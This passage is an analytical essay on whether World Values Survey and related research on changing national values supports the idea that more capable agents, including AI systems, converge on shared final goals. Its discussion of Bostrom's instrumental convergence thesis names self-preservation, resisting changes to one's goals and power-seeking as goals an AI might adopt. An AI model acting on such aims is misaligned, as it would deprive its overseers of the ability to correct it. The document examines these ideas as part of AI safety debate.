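# Does evidence on how societies' values change show that more capable agents come to share goals?

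## The claim that capable agents come to share goals

The convergence claim is that rising capability itself tends to bring agents' final goals closer together. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Capability is how well an agent, or a whole society, can understand the world and achieve its aims. People debate the claim mostly in connection with artificial intelligence. If it is true, the builders of a very capable AI system have some reason to expect that system to want roughly what other capable agents want, even if they did little to give it those wants. Otherwise they have to settle its goals some other way.

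People look first to human history for evidence that capable agents come to share goals, because humans are the only highly capable agents with a long history. That history can seem to support the claim. Over the last few centuries, many societies grew richer and expanded schooling, and many of them also abolished slavery, emancipated women and came to recognise individual rights. Countries with different religions and languages seem to have moved in similar directions without anyone coordinating it. One explanation is that people who understand more about the world also see more clearly what is worth wanting. That explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to humans, so it should apply to any agent that gets smarter, including machines.

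### Who argues this way

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues against the view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Someone who accepts that view in practice, he writes, "can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". Such a person should want agents who already share their values to learn and all others to stay ignorant. Aaronson rejects the view because he thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. He credits it with wider circles of empathy, the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

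Aaronson accepts that intelligence and good goals can be separated. He says that some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin, and that the world would be better off if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons. But he thinks that when the two are fully separated, somebody has usually worked to separate them. He calls his position the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" because he thinks the angle between intelligence and goals is large, but smaller than the right angle that "orthogonal" implies.

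His favourite piece of evidence is the Second World War. He says the Nazi professors were mostly second-rate, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as rare exceptions, while the Allies drew the better minds partly because their side was more moral. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, restates the point as a contrast between leading researchers, most of whom left and spoke out, and large parts of the German population. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of those researchers were Jewish and had reasons to oppose Hitler that had nothing to do with their intellect. It also relies on selected examples rather than a count, and other examples give a different result. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses selected examples too, and finds the ethics of famous scientists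 "all over the map". He describes Darwin as humanitarian, Newton as vindictive and Wernher von Braun as amoral, and includes Shirō Ishii in a short list of scientists who did real evil.

The psychologist Steven Pinker offers a version of the claim with more of a mechanism. According to Big Think's summary of his case, IQ scores rose over the generations, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and the largest gains came on tests of abstract reasoning such as analogies and pattern matching. Pinker suggested that a "moral Flynn effect" might have followed, and said only that the idea was not crazy. Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* goes further and treats the effect as real. It argues that people practised at classing dogs and rabbits together as mammals also get better at seeing members of other groups as the same kind of being as their own kin. If so, the moral change is a by-product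 of the cognitive one, as the convergence claim requires.

Some writers argue for the claim without historical evidence. The post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that if objective moral facts exist, a mind far smarter than any human would discover them, much as it would discover mathematical facts, and would then act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) says humans and AI have a "decent chance" of agreeing if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones. Armstrong traces the same thought to Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), which argues that every agent must, to be consistent, respect other agents' freedom and well-being. These philosophical arguments depend on what moral reasoning can do, so surveys of public opinion provide little direct evidence about them, though they do bear on the historical argument.

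The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen makes a related argument that is easy to confuse with both. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he denies that intelligence and values are separate in large language models, because these models learn from text that humans wrote and absorb human values along with human knowledge. An AI system's values would then resemble ours because of the text it was trained on. Its capability need not contribute to the resemblance, since a weak model trained on the same text would pick up values from it too.

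### Bostrom's two theses

The debate's vocabulary comes largely from *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Capability, as defined above, is a little wider because it also includes a society's wealth and tools. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be unintelligent will probably not stay intelligent.

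Bostrom's thesis could hold even if there are moral facts. He grants for the sake of argument that such facts might exist, and might even motivate anyone who fully grasped them. But an agent could still plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a few instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve a final goal, are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. Philosophers dispute how much this thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalised the idea using decision theory and found some truth in it, but noted that one often cannot rank an agent's options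 by how much power they bring without already knowing the agent's final goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish the strong version on which arguments for AI catastrophe rely.

Even a weak version of the claim makes it hard to infer final goals from changes in societies' values. Suppose two countries with quite different ideas of a good life both come to value schooling because it makes countries rich. A survey would show growing agreement between them, but their final goals might be as far apart as before.

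Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, which he calls goal-content integrity, and this counts more directly against the convergence claim. An agent that wants something now has a reason to keep wanting it, because if it stopped, it would do less to bring that thing about. Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI Alignment Forum entry *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. If more capable agents are better at protecting their goals, capability should preserve whatever differences in goals they started with.

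Bostrom observes that people let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. Sometimes they also change them knowingly, as when someone decides to have a child and expects to come to value it for its own sake. He also lists conditions under which an ideally rational agent would alter its own goals. It might do so to win the trust of partners who can inspect its goals, or because others care what its goals are. These conditions are common in human societies, but it is much less clear whether a powerful AI system would face them. A trend in human values may therefore arise partly because people do not keep their final goals fixed.

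### Three readings of orthogonality

Opponents in this debate often defend and attack different statements. At least three go under the name of orthogonality.

On the *possibility* reading of the orthogonality thesis, almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal can exist. Yudkowsky reads it this way, as saying that at least one possible agent is very intelligent and wants paperclips. He adds a stronger form, on which such an agent need be no more twisted or inefficient than any other, provided making paperclips is not itself intractable. Armstrong's argument for possibility begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No real computer could run AIXI, so he imagines asking such an agent to design a practical successor with the same goal. Someone who denies orthogonality has to say that the design must fail, and that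 a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong wish to build an efficient agent with that goal must fail too. Armstrong excludes only goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use.

The *buildability* reading says that if people can build highly capable AI at all, they could build it with almost any final goal. Armstrong supports this mainly by pointing to the range of goals humans already have. If one person has wanted something, an AI that wants it should be feasible, and designers could extend the range of goals by reinforcement or by combining agents. He claims less here than before, saying that his arguments make this reading more likely but don't prove it. He concludes only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what final goals an agent could have.

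The *independence* reading, the most ambitious, is that capability makes no goal more likely than any other, so knowing how intelligent an agent is would tell you nothing about what it wants. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post written for the effective altruism community, complains that people prove possibility and then assume independence. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" makes this mistake easier, because it probably meant that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible but reads more naturally as a claim that high intelligence goes about equally well with every goal. In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply at most an extremely weak relationship between intelligence and goals. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. These samples are tiny, and the wording plainly affected the answers.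 Whatever the polls show, an argument that something can exist has almost no bearing on how often it will.

In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong conceded that as people learn how AI systems are made, the range of plausible goals will narrow to those designers aim for and those that result from the particular ways they miss. He called the version of the thesis that remains until then "Bayesian", because it is a statement about our ignorance.

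Evidence about human societies bears mainly on one of these readings, independence, which is a statistical claim. If capability reliably goes with certain goals, or with a narrower range of goals, in one large population of agents, that counts against independence, at least for agents of that sort. The same evidence doesn't bear on possibility, because a superintelligence devoted to paperclips would be no less possible if every nation came to hold identical values. It is weak evidence about buildability, since nobody designed those nations' values to a specification. Independence is also the reading Aaronson attacks. He accepts that a paperclip maximiser could exist but rejects what he calls the practically relevant version of the thesis, so his disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than it first appears.

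Refuting the claim that intelligence and motivation are independent would not establish that more capable agents come to share goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates correlation, where intelligence predicts motivation, from convergence, where motivation becomes more predictable as intelligence rises. Capability could shift everyone's goals in a regular way while leaving them as varied as before, or it could make them more varied.

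The other caution is that the evidence comes only from humans. Bostrom pictures all human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours, so a pattern found among humans may not hold for other minds. The post replies that every highly intelligent agent observed so far has come from evolution on Earth, which could mean either that other origins would yield other motives or that no process very unlike evolution can produce intelligence at all. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these possibilities, but the first seems the safer assumption for someone designing a machine.

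### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the inference from societies to AI runs through five premises.

1. Societies' values move in a common direction as wealth and technology grow.
2. The movement brings them closer together.
3. Growing capability causes it.
4. What changes are final goals.
5. The same cause would act on AI systems.

If all five premises hold, more capable AI systems should tend towards shared final goals. The argument depends on every one of them.

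People who find the argument persuasive tend to state premise 1 but treat it as if it were premise 2. Societies' values can all move in the same direction without the differences between them shrinking, and whether those differences have shrunk depends on how one measures them. Aaronson's remark has the same problem. He says that education improved people's goals, which is a claim about direction. This implies agreement only if there is one best set of goals and everyone is approaching it.

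Premise 3 faces rival explanations. Countries that grew rich also traded with one another, copied one another's schools and laws, and watched one another's films. Any of that could spread values without anybody understanding the world better. A moral Flynn effect would support premise 3 in a way that imitation of whichever countries happened to be powerful would not.

Premise 4 fails to the extent that the shifts are in instrumental goals or beliefs. For example, a parent who stops insisting on obedience may want the same thing their own parents wanted, a child who does well in life, and may have noticed that employers now reward other traits.

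No survey of human beings can establish premise 5, which depends on what caused the human pattern. If the cause was wider empathy, an AI system needs something that functions like empathy before the same process can start in it. The pattern is more likely to transfer if reasoning alone caused it. So even a sceptic about the first four premises can learn something by asking what would have to be true of a machine for the pattern to repeat.

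### The World Values Survey

Repeated surveys of whole populations can test premises 1 and 2, which lists of admirable and wicked scientists cannot. The longest broad series is the World Values Survey, founded in 1981 by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan. National teams put a common questionnaire, translated into local languages, to representative samples of adults, mostly in face-to-face interviews at home, according to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*. The questionnaire now has more than 200 questions on topics such as religion, family, work, politics, trust and tolerance. The samples are modest. World Values Survey records show a minimum of 1,000 people per country up to 2012, and a required effective size of 1,200 in the 2017–2022 wave for countries with more than two million inhabitants. A new wave starts about every five years. Alexander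 (2022), in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, counts seven finished waves across 120 societies, and Policy Institute at King's' *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* reports over 450,000 respondents in total. An eighth wave began in January 2024. The University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page gives 2026 as its planned end, while Alexander expects it to run until the end of 2028. Each wave has new respondents, so the survey can show how countries change over time but not how individuals do.

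Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel reduced the answers to two axes, which form the survey's cultural map. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Inglehart's values* lists the questions behind it: how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion can be justified, how proud the respondent is of their nationality, whether more respect for authority would be good, and which qualities children should learn at home, with obedience and religious faith at one end and independence and determination at the other. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. It draws on how happy people are, whether they have signed or would sign a petition, whether homosexuality can be justified, whether most people can be trusted, and whether they would put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a greater say in government. An older explanation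 of the map, hosted by KTH in Stockholm, reports that the two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on these ten indicators. The axes therefore summarize the ten questions well, but they are a much less complete summary of what people care about, and some of the indicators, including happiness and trust, are not goals.

A country's place on the map is its average on each axis. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement says that populations move from the lower left to the upper right, towards secular and self-expression values, as they become more prosperous, better educated and longer-lived. It describes humanity as a whole as in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression". This is a confident statement of premise 1. But the same announcement calls countries' positions relative to one another "astoundingly stable" since the early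 1980s, which would be unexpected if premise 2 were equally secure.

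## What counts as values converging

Stable relative positions on the cultural map don't show whether societies are getting closer, because countries can stay in the same order on a scale while the distance between the highest and lowest doubles. Researchers use "convergence" for several different findings, and the same survey answers can support one and contradict another.

### Four patterns and the data they need

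The weakest pattern is a common direction, in which many societies' average values move the same way, whether or not they get closer together. Two comparable surveys in each country are enough to show this, but they must be far enough apart in time because values change slowly. The *Online Appendix* (2022) to the *Journal of Democracy* article "Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted" tracks emancipative values, Welzel's term for values that favour individual freedom and choice over obedience to the group. It uses only the 74 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1995 and 2020, because shorter records would make change look smaller than it was.

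In the strict sense, values converge when societies' average values move closer together. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) convert 40 World Values Survey questions to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate each country's average answer to each. For each wave of the survey, they then calculate the standard deviation of those averages, which is roughly their typical distance from the mean. They also measure how far each country is from the median country across all 40 questions, to identify which countries are moving away from the rest.

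A test of whether the spread of values has changed needs the same countries at every date, because adding a country with very unusual values raises the spread even if nobody has changed their mind. Jackson and Medvedev's comparison of pairs of countries covered 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the seventh. They therefore repeated the analysis on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and still found growing differences.

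Catching up is a different matter. It means that the societies that started furthest behind change fastest, and testing it takes each society's starting level and its later change. Economists, who study the same problem with incomes, call this beta-convergence and call a falling spread sigma-convergence. Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, show that the spread cannot fall without catching up, but that catching up can happen while the spread grows. Suppose every economy closes a fraction β of its distance from a shared destination in each period, while random shocks knock it up or down. Then, approximately,

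new variance = (1 − β)² × old variance + variance of the shocks

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If β is 0.1 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.05, the spread settles at about 0.11. A group of economies that starts with a spread of 0.05 will see it more than double, even though the laggards are catching up the whole time.

Young and colleagues found that poorer US counties tended to grow faster than richer ones between 1970 and 1998, yet the standard deviation of log income across the 3,058 counties they studied rose from 0.273 to 0.289. The standard deviation rose significantly within 24 states, and 16 of those also showed significant catching up. In surveys of values, sampling error can also look like catching up, because a country whose first sample happened to give an unusually low score will probably score higher next time.

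The remaining possibility is that societies converge only with others that are equally rich. To test this, researchers need each country's wealth at the time of each survey, and enough pairs of countries with similar wealth and different pasts. Hong Kong and Canada are one such pair. Jackson and Medvedev put both at about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 by 2020. Over that time, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

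A good reason to measure gaps between countries by subtraction is that ratios depend on which end of the scale counts as zero. Both scores rose by about half, so the ratio between them barely changed. But if the same answers are scored as rejection of homosexuality, the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.2, while the difference between the countries is the same either way.

Economists have a related idea, conditional convergence, in which each country approaches a long-run income level set by its own circumstances. Countries can converge in this sense while their incomes move apart. Young and colleagues describe two economies with equal incomes, one already at its long-run level and the other far below a higher one. The second grows faster as it approaches its long-run level, which opens a gap between them. If a society's religious or political past determines where its values settle in the long run,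 societies' values could move apart in the same way.

Whether values appear to converge depends as much on the questions asked as on the measure used. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (Kaasa and Minkov, 2020) compared the same 18 countries in 1995–1998 and 2010–2014 and found a common shift towards the traits of rich Western countries. The countries converged on the qualities parents want in children but diverged on moral questions such as abortion and divorce. The distances between them stayed about the same on the importance of things like work and family.

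A bare statement that cultures converged is therefore hard to interpret. In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You report that culture "converged substantially" in the same decades in which poor countries began to catch up with rich ones in income. This need not contradict Jackson and Medvedev's finding that values have diverged, since low-scoring countries can catch up while the spread grows, and two research teams can measure different values.

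### A simple model of heritage and wealth

A toy model helps to separate these patterns. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

v = h + b·w + c·h·w

Here v is a society's score on some value, w is its wealth, and h is the contribution of its cultural heritage, meaning the religious, political and economic past it brings to modern development. The number b is the effect of wealth that all societies share, and c indicates whether wealth weakens or strengthens the effect of heritage.

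For two equally rich societies, the common push b drops out, and the gap between them is

(h₁ − h₂)(1 + c·w)

If c is below zero, the gap between two societies' values shrinks as both grow richer. If c is zero, their values change in parallel, and if c is above zero, they move apart. For example, suppose societies A and B have heritage scores of 0.6 and 0.2, b is 0.3, and wealth rises from 0 to 2 in both (the units are arbitrary).

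| c | A moves from 0.6 to | B moves from 0.2 to | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Both societies rise in every row, so someone who looked only at the direction of change could not tell the three cases apart.

The three rows correspond to views that people hold. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, compares one popular view of modernisation to radiation, which affects people regardless of what they believe. He says it would be logical to expect such a force to shrink cultural differences. But in the model, a force that acts equally on everyone is b, which doesn't change the gap. The gap shrinks only if c is negative or the leading society reaches a ceiling first. Inglehart expected "parallel trajectories", which means c is zero. Talhelm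 himself proposes that modernisation sometimes works like water on a seed, because it gives people resources that they use to pursue what they already valued. In that case, c is positive.

The formula for the gap holds only when the two societies are equally rich. Suppose c is zero, so wealth does not amplify heritage, but A's wealth reaches 2 while B's reaches only 1. A ends at 1.2 and B at 0.5, so the gap widens from 0.4 to 0.7. If B grows faster instead, the gap falls to 0.1. A rising spread across all countries may therefore reflect only unequal economic growth, and a falling one may reflect poor countries getting richer. Pairs of societies with similar wealth are useful for this reason. Talhelm finds some within China, where average output per person in 1982 was 708 yuan in provinces with a history of rice farming and 613 yuan in provinces with a history of wheat farming.

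The model's straight lines can hold only over a limited range of wealth. With c at −0.25, the gap vanishes when wealth reaches 4 and then reverses, which is implausible. The model also treats heritage and wealth as separate inputs, but some scholars think the West grew rich partly because it was already individualistic. If they are right, comparing countries at equal wealth removes some of the effect of heritage along with the effect of wealth.

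### How delay can look like divergence

The model also assumes that wealth affects values immediately. If the effect takes decades, two societies whose values will eventually converge can seem to be diverging permanently.

Two hypothetical societies adopt a new value along the same S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as nearly everyone comes to hold it. The share of people who hold the value in year t is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1(t − m))), where 0.1 is the rate per year and m is the year the share reaches one half. The societies differ only in m, which is 1990 for one and 2030 for the other.

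| Year | Early society | Late society | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 1990 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 2010 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 2030 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2070 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A researcher who surveyed both societies from 1981 to 2022, the period Jackson and Medvedev cover, would see the gap between them grow from 0.28 to 0.65. The researcher would have forty years of good data showing divergence, but would be wrong to conclude that the two societies would end up with different values.

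Jackson and Medvedev raise this possibility themselves. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have grown rich without becoming less religious, and one explanation is that they have not been rich for long enough. Another is that Islam became part of an Arab identity after colonial rule, and that wealth gave people the means to assert that identity. If the second explanation is right, the difference should last.

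The direct way to tell a delay from a lasting difference is to check whether the late society repeats the early one's path. If it is only delayed, the late society in the example should reach 12 percent in 2010, as the early society did in 1970, and then keep climbing past 50 percent. If the difference is lasting, the late society will level off well below the early one or never start to climb. These outcomes are hard to tell apart early on because the curve starts out nearly flat. Between 1990 and 1995 the late society moves only from about 2 percent to 3 percent, a change that samples of a thousand people would barely detect.

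Comparing generations gives an earlier sign of convergence. If one society is changing in the same way as another, only later, its young people should already differ from their elders in the direction the earlier society took. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025), in *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, apply this test to religion, using Pew Research Center surveys from 111 countries. They propose that attendance at worship falls first, then the importance people give to religion, and finally the share who say they belong to one. In Senegal, which is still very religious, people under 40 differ from older people only in attendance. In Denmark, which is very secular, the difference is overwhelmingly in belonging. We would expect this pattern if the two countries were at different stages of the same decline.

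Israel and eastern post-communist countries such as Russia and Georgia are exceptions. In the post-communist countries, the differences between generations are small and sometimes reversed. Traditionally Muslim countries show only the first two steps so far. Stolz and colleagues treat a ranking of countries from most to least religious as if it were a sequence in time, and they could check this directly in only the 17 countries with at least five waves of data.

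The hardest cases are the most religious countries, such as Niger and Mali, where the young are about as religious as the old. Stolz and colleagues infer that the decline has not begun there. Someone who expects a lasting difference would predict the same pattern, so we cannot yet use these countries to choose between the two views. Even where the young are less religious, they might become more so as they age, as their parents did. Ruling this out requires repeated surveys that track people born in the same years as they get older.

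### Whether answers mean the same thing everywhere

All these comparisons assume that a score of 0.5 in one country means what it means in another. A translation may shift the sense of a question, people in some places may avoid the ends of a scale, and some may give the answer they think respectable. Survey methodologists call the property they want measurement invariance: a questionnaire measures the same concept in the same way in every group. They usually test it by treating each answer as a starting point, plus the underlying attitude multiplied by some weight, plus noise. They then check three levels:

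- *Configural* invariance: the same questions go together in every country.
- *Metric* invariance: the weights are equal too, so a given change in attitude moves the answers by the same amount everywhere.
- *Scalar* invariance: the starting points are equal as well, so people with the same attitude give the same answers on average.

The patterns described above differ in how comparable the answers must be. Showing that countries are moving in a common direction requires only that a question keep its meaning within each country over time, because a constant bias in one country's answers doesn't affect the measured change in that country. Comparing the size of changes between countries requires equal weights. Measuring the spread at any one date also requires equal starting points, which in practice researchers most often fail to establish.

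Political scientists have argued for a decade about whether survey measures of values are comparable across countries, mostly over indices that combine several questions. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this for the self-expression index, and *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* lists their work among several studies in which World Values Survey measures often failed such tests. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls trying much the same test with Hermann Dülmer. The answers differed so much between countries that the statistical models never reached a solution.

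*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov 2018) tested Welzel's index, which combines twelve questions under the headings of autonomy, equality, choice and voice. The index failed even the configural level, meaning that its questions are not related to one another in the same way in every country, so the same total may reflect different mixtures of attitudes in different places. But using a newer method that tolerates small differences between countries, Sokolov found that the "choice" questions, about homosexuality, abortion and divorce, can be compared. These three are among the questions on which Jackson and Medvedev find the sharpest divergence, so that part of their result has better support than the index's overall failure might suggest.

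Welzel and Inglehart rejected the test itself. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they argue that researchers should judge an index by how well it predicts other things, and that an index can predict well at the country level even if answers to its questions don't correlate among individuals. In Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complains more bluntly that scholars throw out useful measures because they insist on internal coherence. In his side's view, the questions jointly define the index, much as a cost-of-living index adds up rent and food without assuming that they rise together.

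In a later reply, *Non-invariance?* (2023), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, including Inglehart, point out that survey scales have a minimum and a maximum. If almost everyone in a country says that homosexuality is never justifiable, their answers hardly vary, so they cannot correlate strongly with anything else. The questions then seem not to go together in that country, even if people there understand them well. On this view, much of the failure comes from countries having very different averages.

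Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer that statistical methods for ordered answer categories already exist and that Welzel's side ignores them. They add that using an index to predict other things assumes that its scores are comparable. A simulation by Sokolov shows how country-specific biases can add to the correlations between countries' average attitudes. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, stand by their position and offer a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales are enough to produce failures of invariance.

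Welzel's side is right that a failed test doesn't show that people misunderstood the questions, but that doesn't make the scores good enough to measure convergence. An index can rank countries sensibly and predict which are democratic but still measure the distances between them poorly, and the spread depends on those distances. Jackson and Medvedev avoid part of the problem by analysing each question separately instead of combining them in an index. But then the usual tests can't be run, because they need several questions about the same attitude.

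### What scales and averages hide

The ends of a scale also limit the spread. If the average across all countries is m on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the country averages cannot exceed the square root of m(1 − m), which is 0.3 when m is 0.1 and 0.5 when m is 0.5. When almost every country rejects something, the country averages must be close together, so the spread has to rise if some countries then become more accepting. It has to fall again as acceptance becomes nearly universal. Any uneven change would therefore produce some of the divergence seen on a newly contested question, and that part is weak evidence about whether the disagreement will last.

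Another problem is that countries' average scores can converge while individuals' scores do not. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and everyone in one scores 0.3 on some question while everyone in the other scores 0.7. Later, half the people in each country score 0 and half score 1. Both averages are now 0.5, so the spread between the countries has fallen to zero, but the standard deviation across all individuals has risen from 0.2 to 0.5.

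A milder version of this appears in the surveys. Jackson and Medvedev measure disagreement within countries as well as between them, and find that internally divided countries such as India and South Africa tend to be closer to the middle of the global range. Their averages resemble other countries' partly because opposing views cancel out. The measure of spread between countries also counts each country once, so Uruguay affects it as much as China does.

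For a claim about agents coming to share goals, disagreement between individuals matters at least as much as differences between national averages. *Endogenous Partitions* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2023) examines disagreement between individuals by using World Values Survey answers from 81 countries to sort people into groups whose members answer alike, without using religion, ethnicity or any other label chosen in advance.

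## How values shift as societies grow richer

Premise 1 requires only that societies' values move in the same direction, not that they converge. Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, proposed a mechanism that would produce such a shift. The mechanism implies whose values should change and how fast, so researchers can test it with more than a comparison of rich and poor countries.

### Scarcity, youth and the replacement of generations

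One part of Inglehart's explanation, the scarcity hypothesis, is that people give priority to whatever they lack. Someone who may not eat next month cares more about a steady wage than about free speech, though they may want both. Once people take survival for granted, they give more weight to freedom, self-expression and quality of life. In his lecture on the surveys, *Modernisation, Cultural Change and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart attributes this sense of security to the welfare state as well as to economic growth, so income is only a rough guide to it.

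The socialisation hypothesis is that people form their basic values largely in youth and mostly keep them. A woman who grew up in a famine and became comfortable at fifty should still have many of the priorities she learned as a girl. Growth therefore changes a society's values after a delay, as people raised in security replace elders who grew up without it. *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values* (Inglehart, 2007) applies this to the generations born after the Second World War in rich countries. Their elders had mostly *materialist* priorities, such as order and stable prices, while the young leaned more towards *postmaterialist* ones, such as free speech and a greater say in government.

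An example with invented numbers shows how slow this is. Suppose adult life runs from 18 to 78 and every birth year has the same number of people, so one sixtieth of adults are replaced each year. If 60 percent of those coming of age hold some new value and only 20 percent of those dying do, the share of adults who hold it rises by 40/60, or two-thirds of a percentage point, a year, which is about 13 points in twenty years. The rise would also continue for decades after the economic growth that started it had stopped.

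### Whether generations differ as predicted

A 1970 survey found a large age gap in values in several European countries. Materialists vastly outnumbered postmaterialists among the oldest people, while postmaterialists were slightly ahead in the post-war generation. Inglehart predicted in print that the young would not grow out of their values, as a sceptic might have expected. He followed the same birth cohorts (people born in the same years) to 1999 and says they were "pretty much where they were thirty years ago". By then, all of the countries had moved towards postmaterialism, and in most of them postmaterialists were at least as common as materialists.

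This evidence is not quite conclusive, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so arithmetic alone cannot separate the steady effects of ageing, birth date and the times. The cohorts might have become more materialist with age while events made them less materialist by the same amount. Evidence from poor countries makes that unlikely. If ageing itself changed people's values, old and young would differ everywhere. But Inglehart and Welzel, in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, found no such differences in low-income societies that had gone five decades without substantial growth, and in agrarian societies the young were at least as religious as the old. The differences were large in rich postindustrial societies, where most people work in services.

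Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015), in *Emancipating Sexuality*, tested the link to conditions in youth more directly. They divided each of 85 societies into six birth cohorts, giving 510 groups, and scored each group's acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce from 0 to 1. They also combined life expectancy, fertility, education, income and income equality into an index of "life opportunities". A country's score on this index while a cohort was growing up predicted that cohort's present answers fairly well.

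Replacement is probably not the only process, though. Alexander and colleagues found that average acceptance rose by 0.20 between 1981 and 2008 in eleven postindustrial societies surveyed in both years. In the simplified population above, about 45 percent of adults would have been replaced over those 27 years. For replacement alone to produce the rise, the cohorts coming of age would have had to score about 0.44 higher than those dying, which is more than half the gap between Bangladesh (0.03) and Sweden (0.80). That is possible, but it seems more likely that many adults also changed their minds, at least about sex and the family. If so, values can respond to events faster than the socialisation hypothesis suggests.

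### From resources to freedoms

Inglehart explains this trend by stressing that secure people stop worrying about survival. Welzel stresses instead that people with more options get more use out of freedom. A guarantee of free expression does little for someone who cannot read and works every waking hour. It becomes worth having and defending once that person has schooling, some money and contact with people beyond their village.

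Welzel (2014), in *Freedom Rising*, a presentation of his book of that name, sets the process out as a sequence:

1. Technological progress gives ordinary people more *action resources*, which may be material, intellectual or "connective", meaning their links with other people.
2. Freedoms become more useful to them, and they come to value freedoms more. Their emancipative values rise.
3. They press for *civic entitlements*, which are legal guarantees of personal autonomy and political participation, and eventually get them.

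Welzel's idea of a "utility ladder of freedoms" assumes that people come to value what is useful for living under their circumstances. In *Evolution, empowerment and emancipation*, Welzel and Inglehart (2013) say that universal freedoms become "instrumental" to taking the chances that a more promising life offers. This leaves open whether people also come to want freedom for its own sake.

The sequence predicts that the resources people share with others in their society affect their values more than any additional resources they have as individuals. Emancipative values include respect for other people's freedom, and people grant that more readily to those who grant it in return. A rich man's values in a poor country should therefore change less than his own wealth would suggest. Alexander and colleagues tested this with about 130,000 respondents in 89 societies. They found that opportunities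 common in a society strengthened people's emancipative values on sexual freedoms more than opportunities particular to individuals did.

Welzel, Inglehart and Klingemann (2003) also provide good evidence that the three stages go together, finding that societies with more individual resources tend to have stronger emancipative values and more effective democracy. To see which comes first, Welzel related each stage to the others about ten years earlier in 357 groups, each a birth cohort in one country. He concluded that influence runs mainly from resources to values to entitlements. But the survey began only in 1981, so he had to estimate values in earlier decades from what older people said later. These estimates are reliable only if those people's values had not changed. *The Human Empowerment Sequence and the Development of Libertarian Values* (2017), which proposes an adjustment to the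 theory, still credits Welzel with strong evidence that resources come before the values that lead people to seek freedom.

Only the step from resources to values bears on premise 1. The step to political freedom could fail without damaging it.

### What industry and services each change

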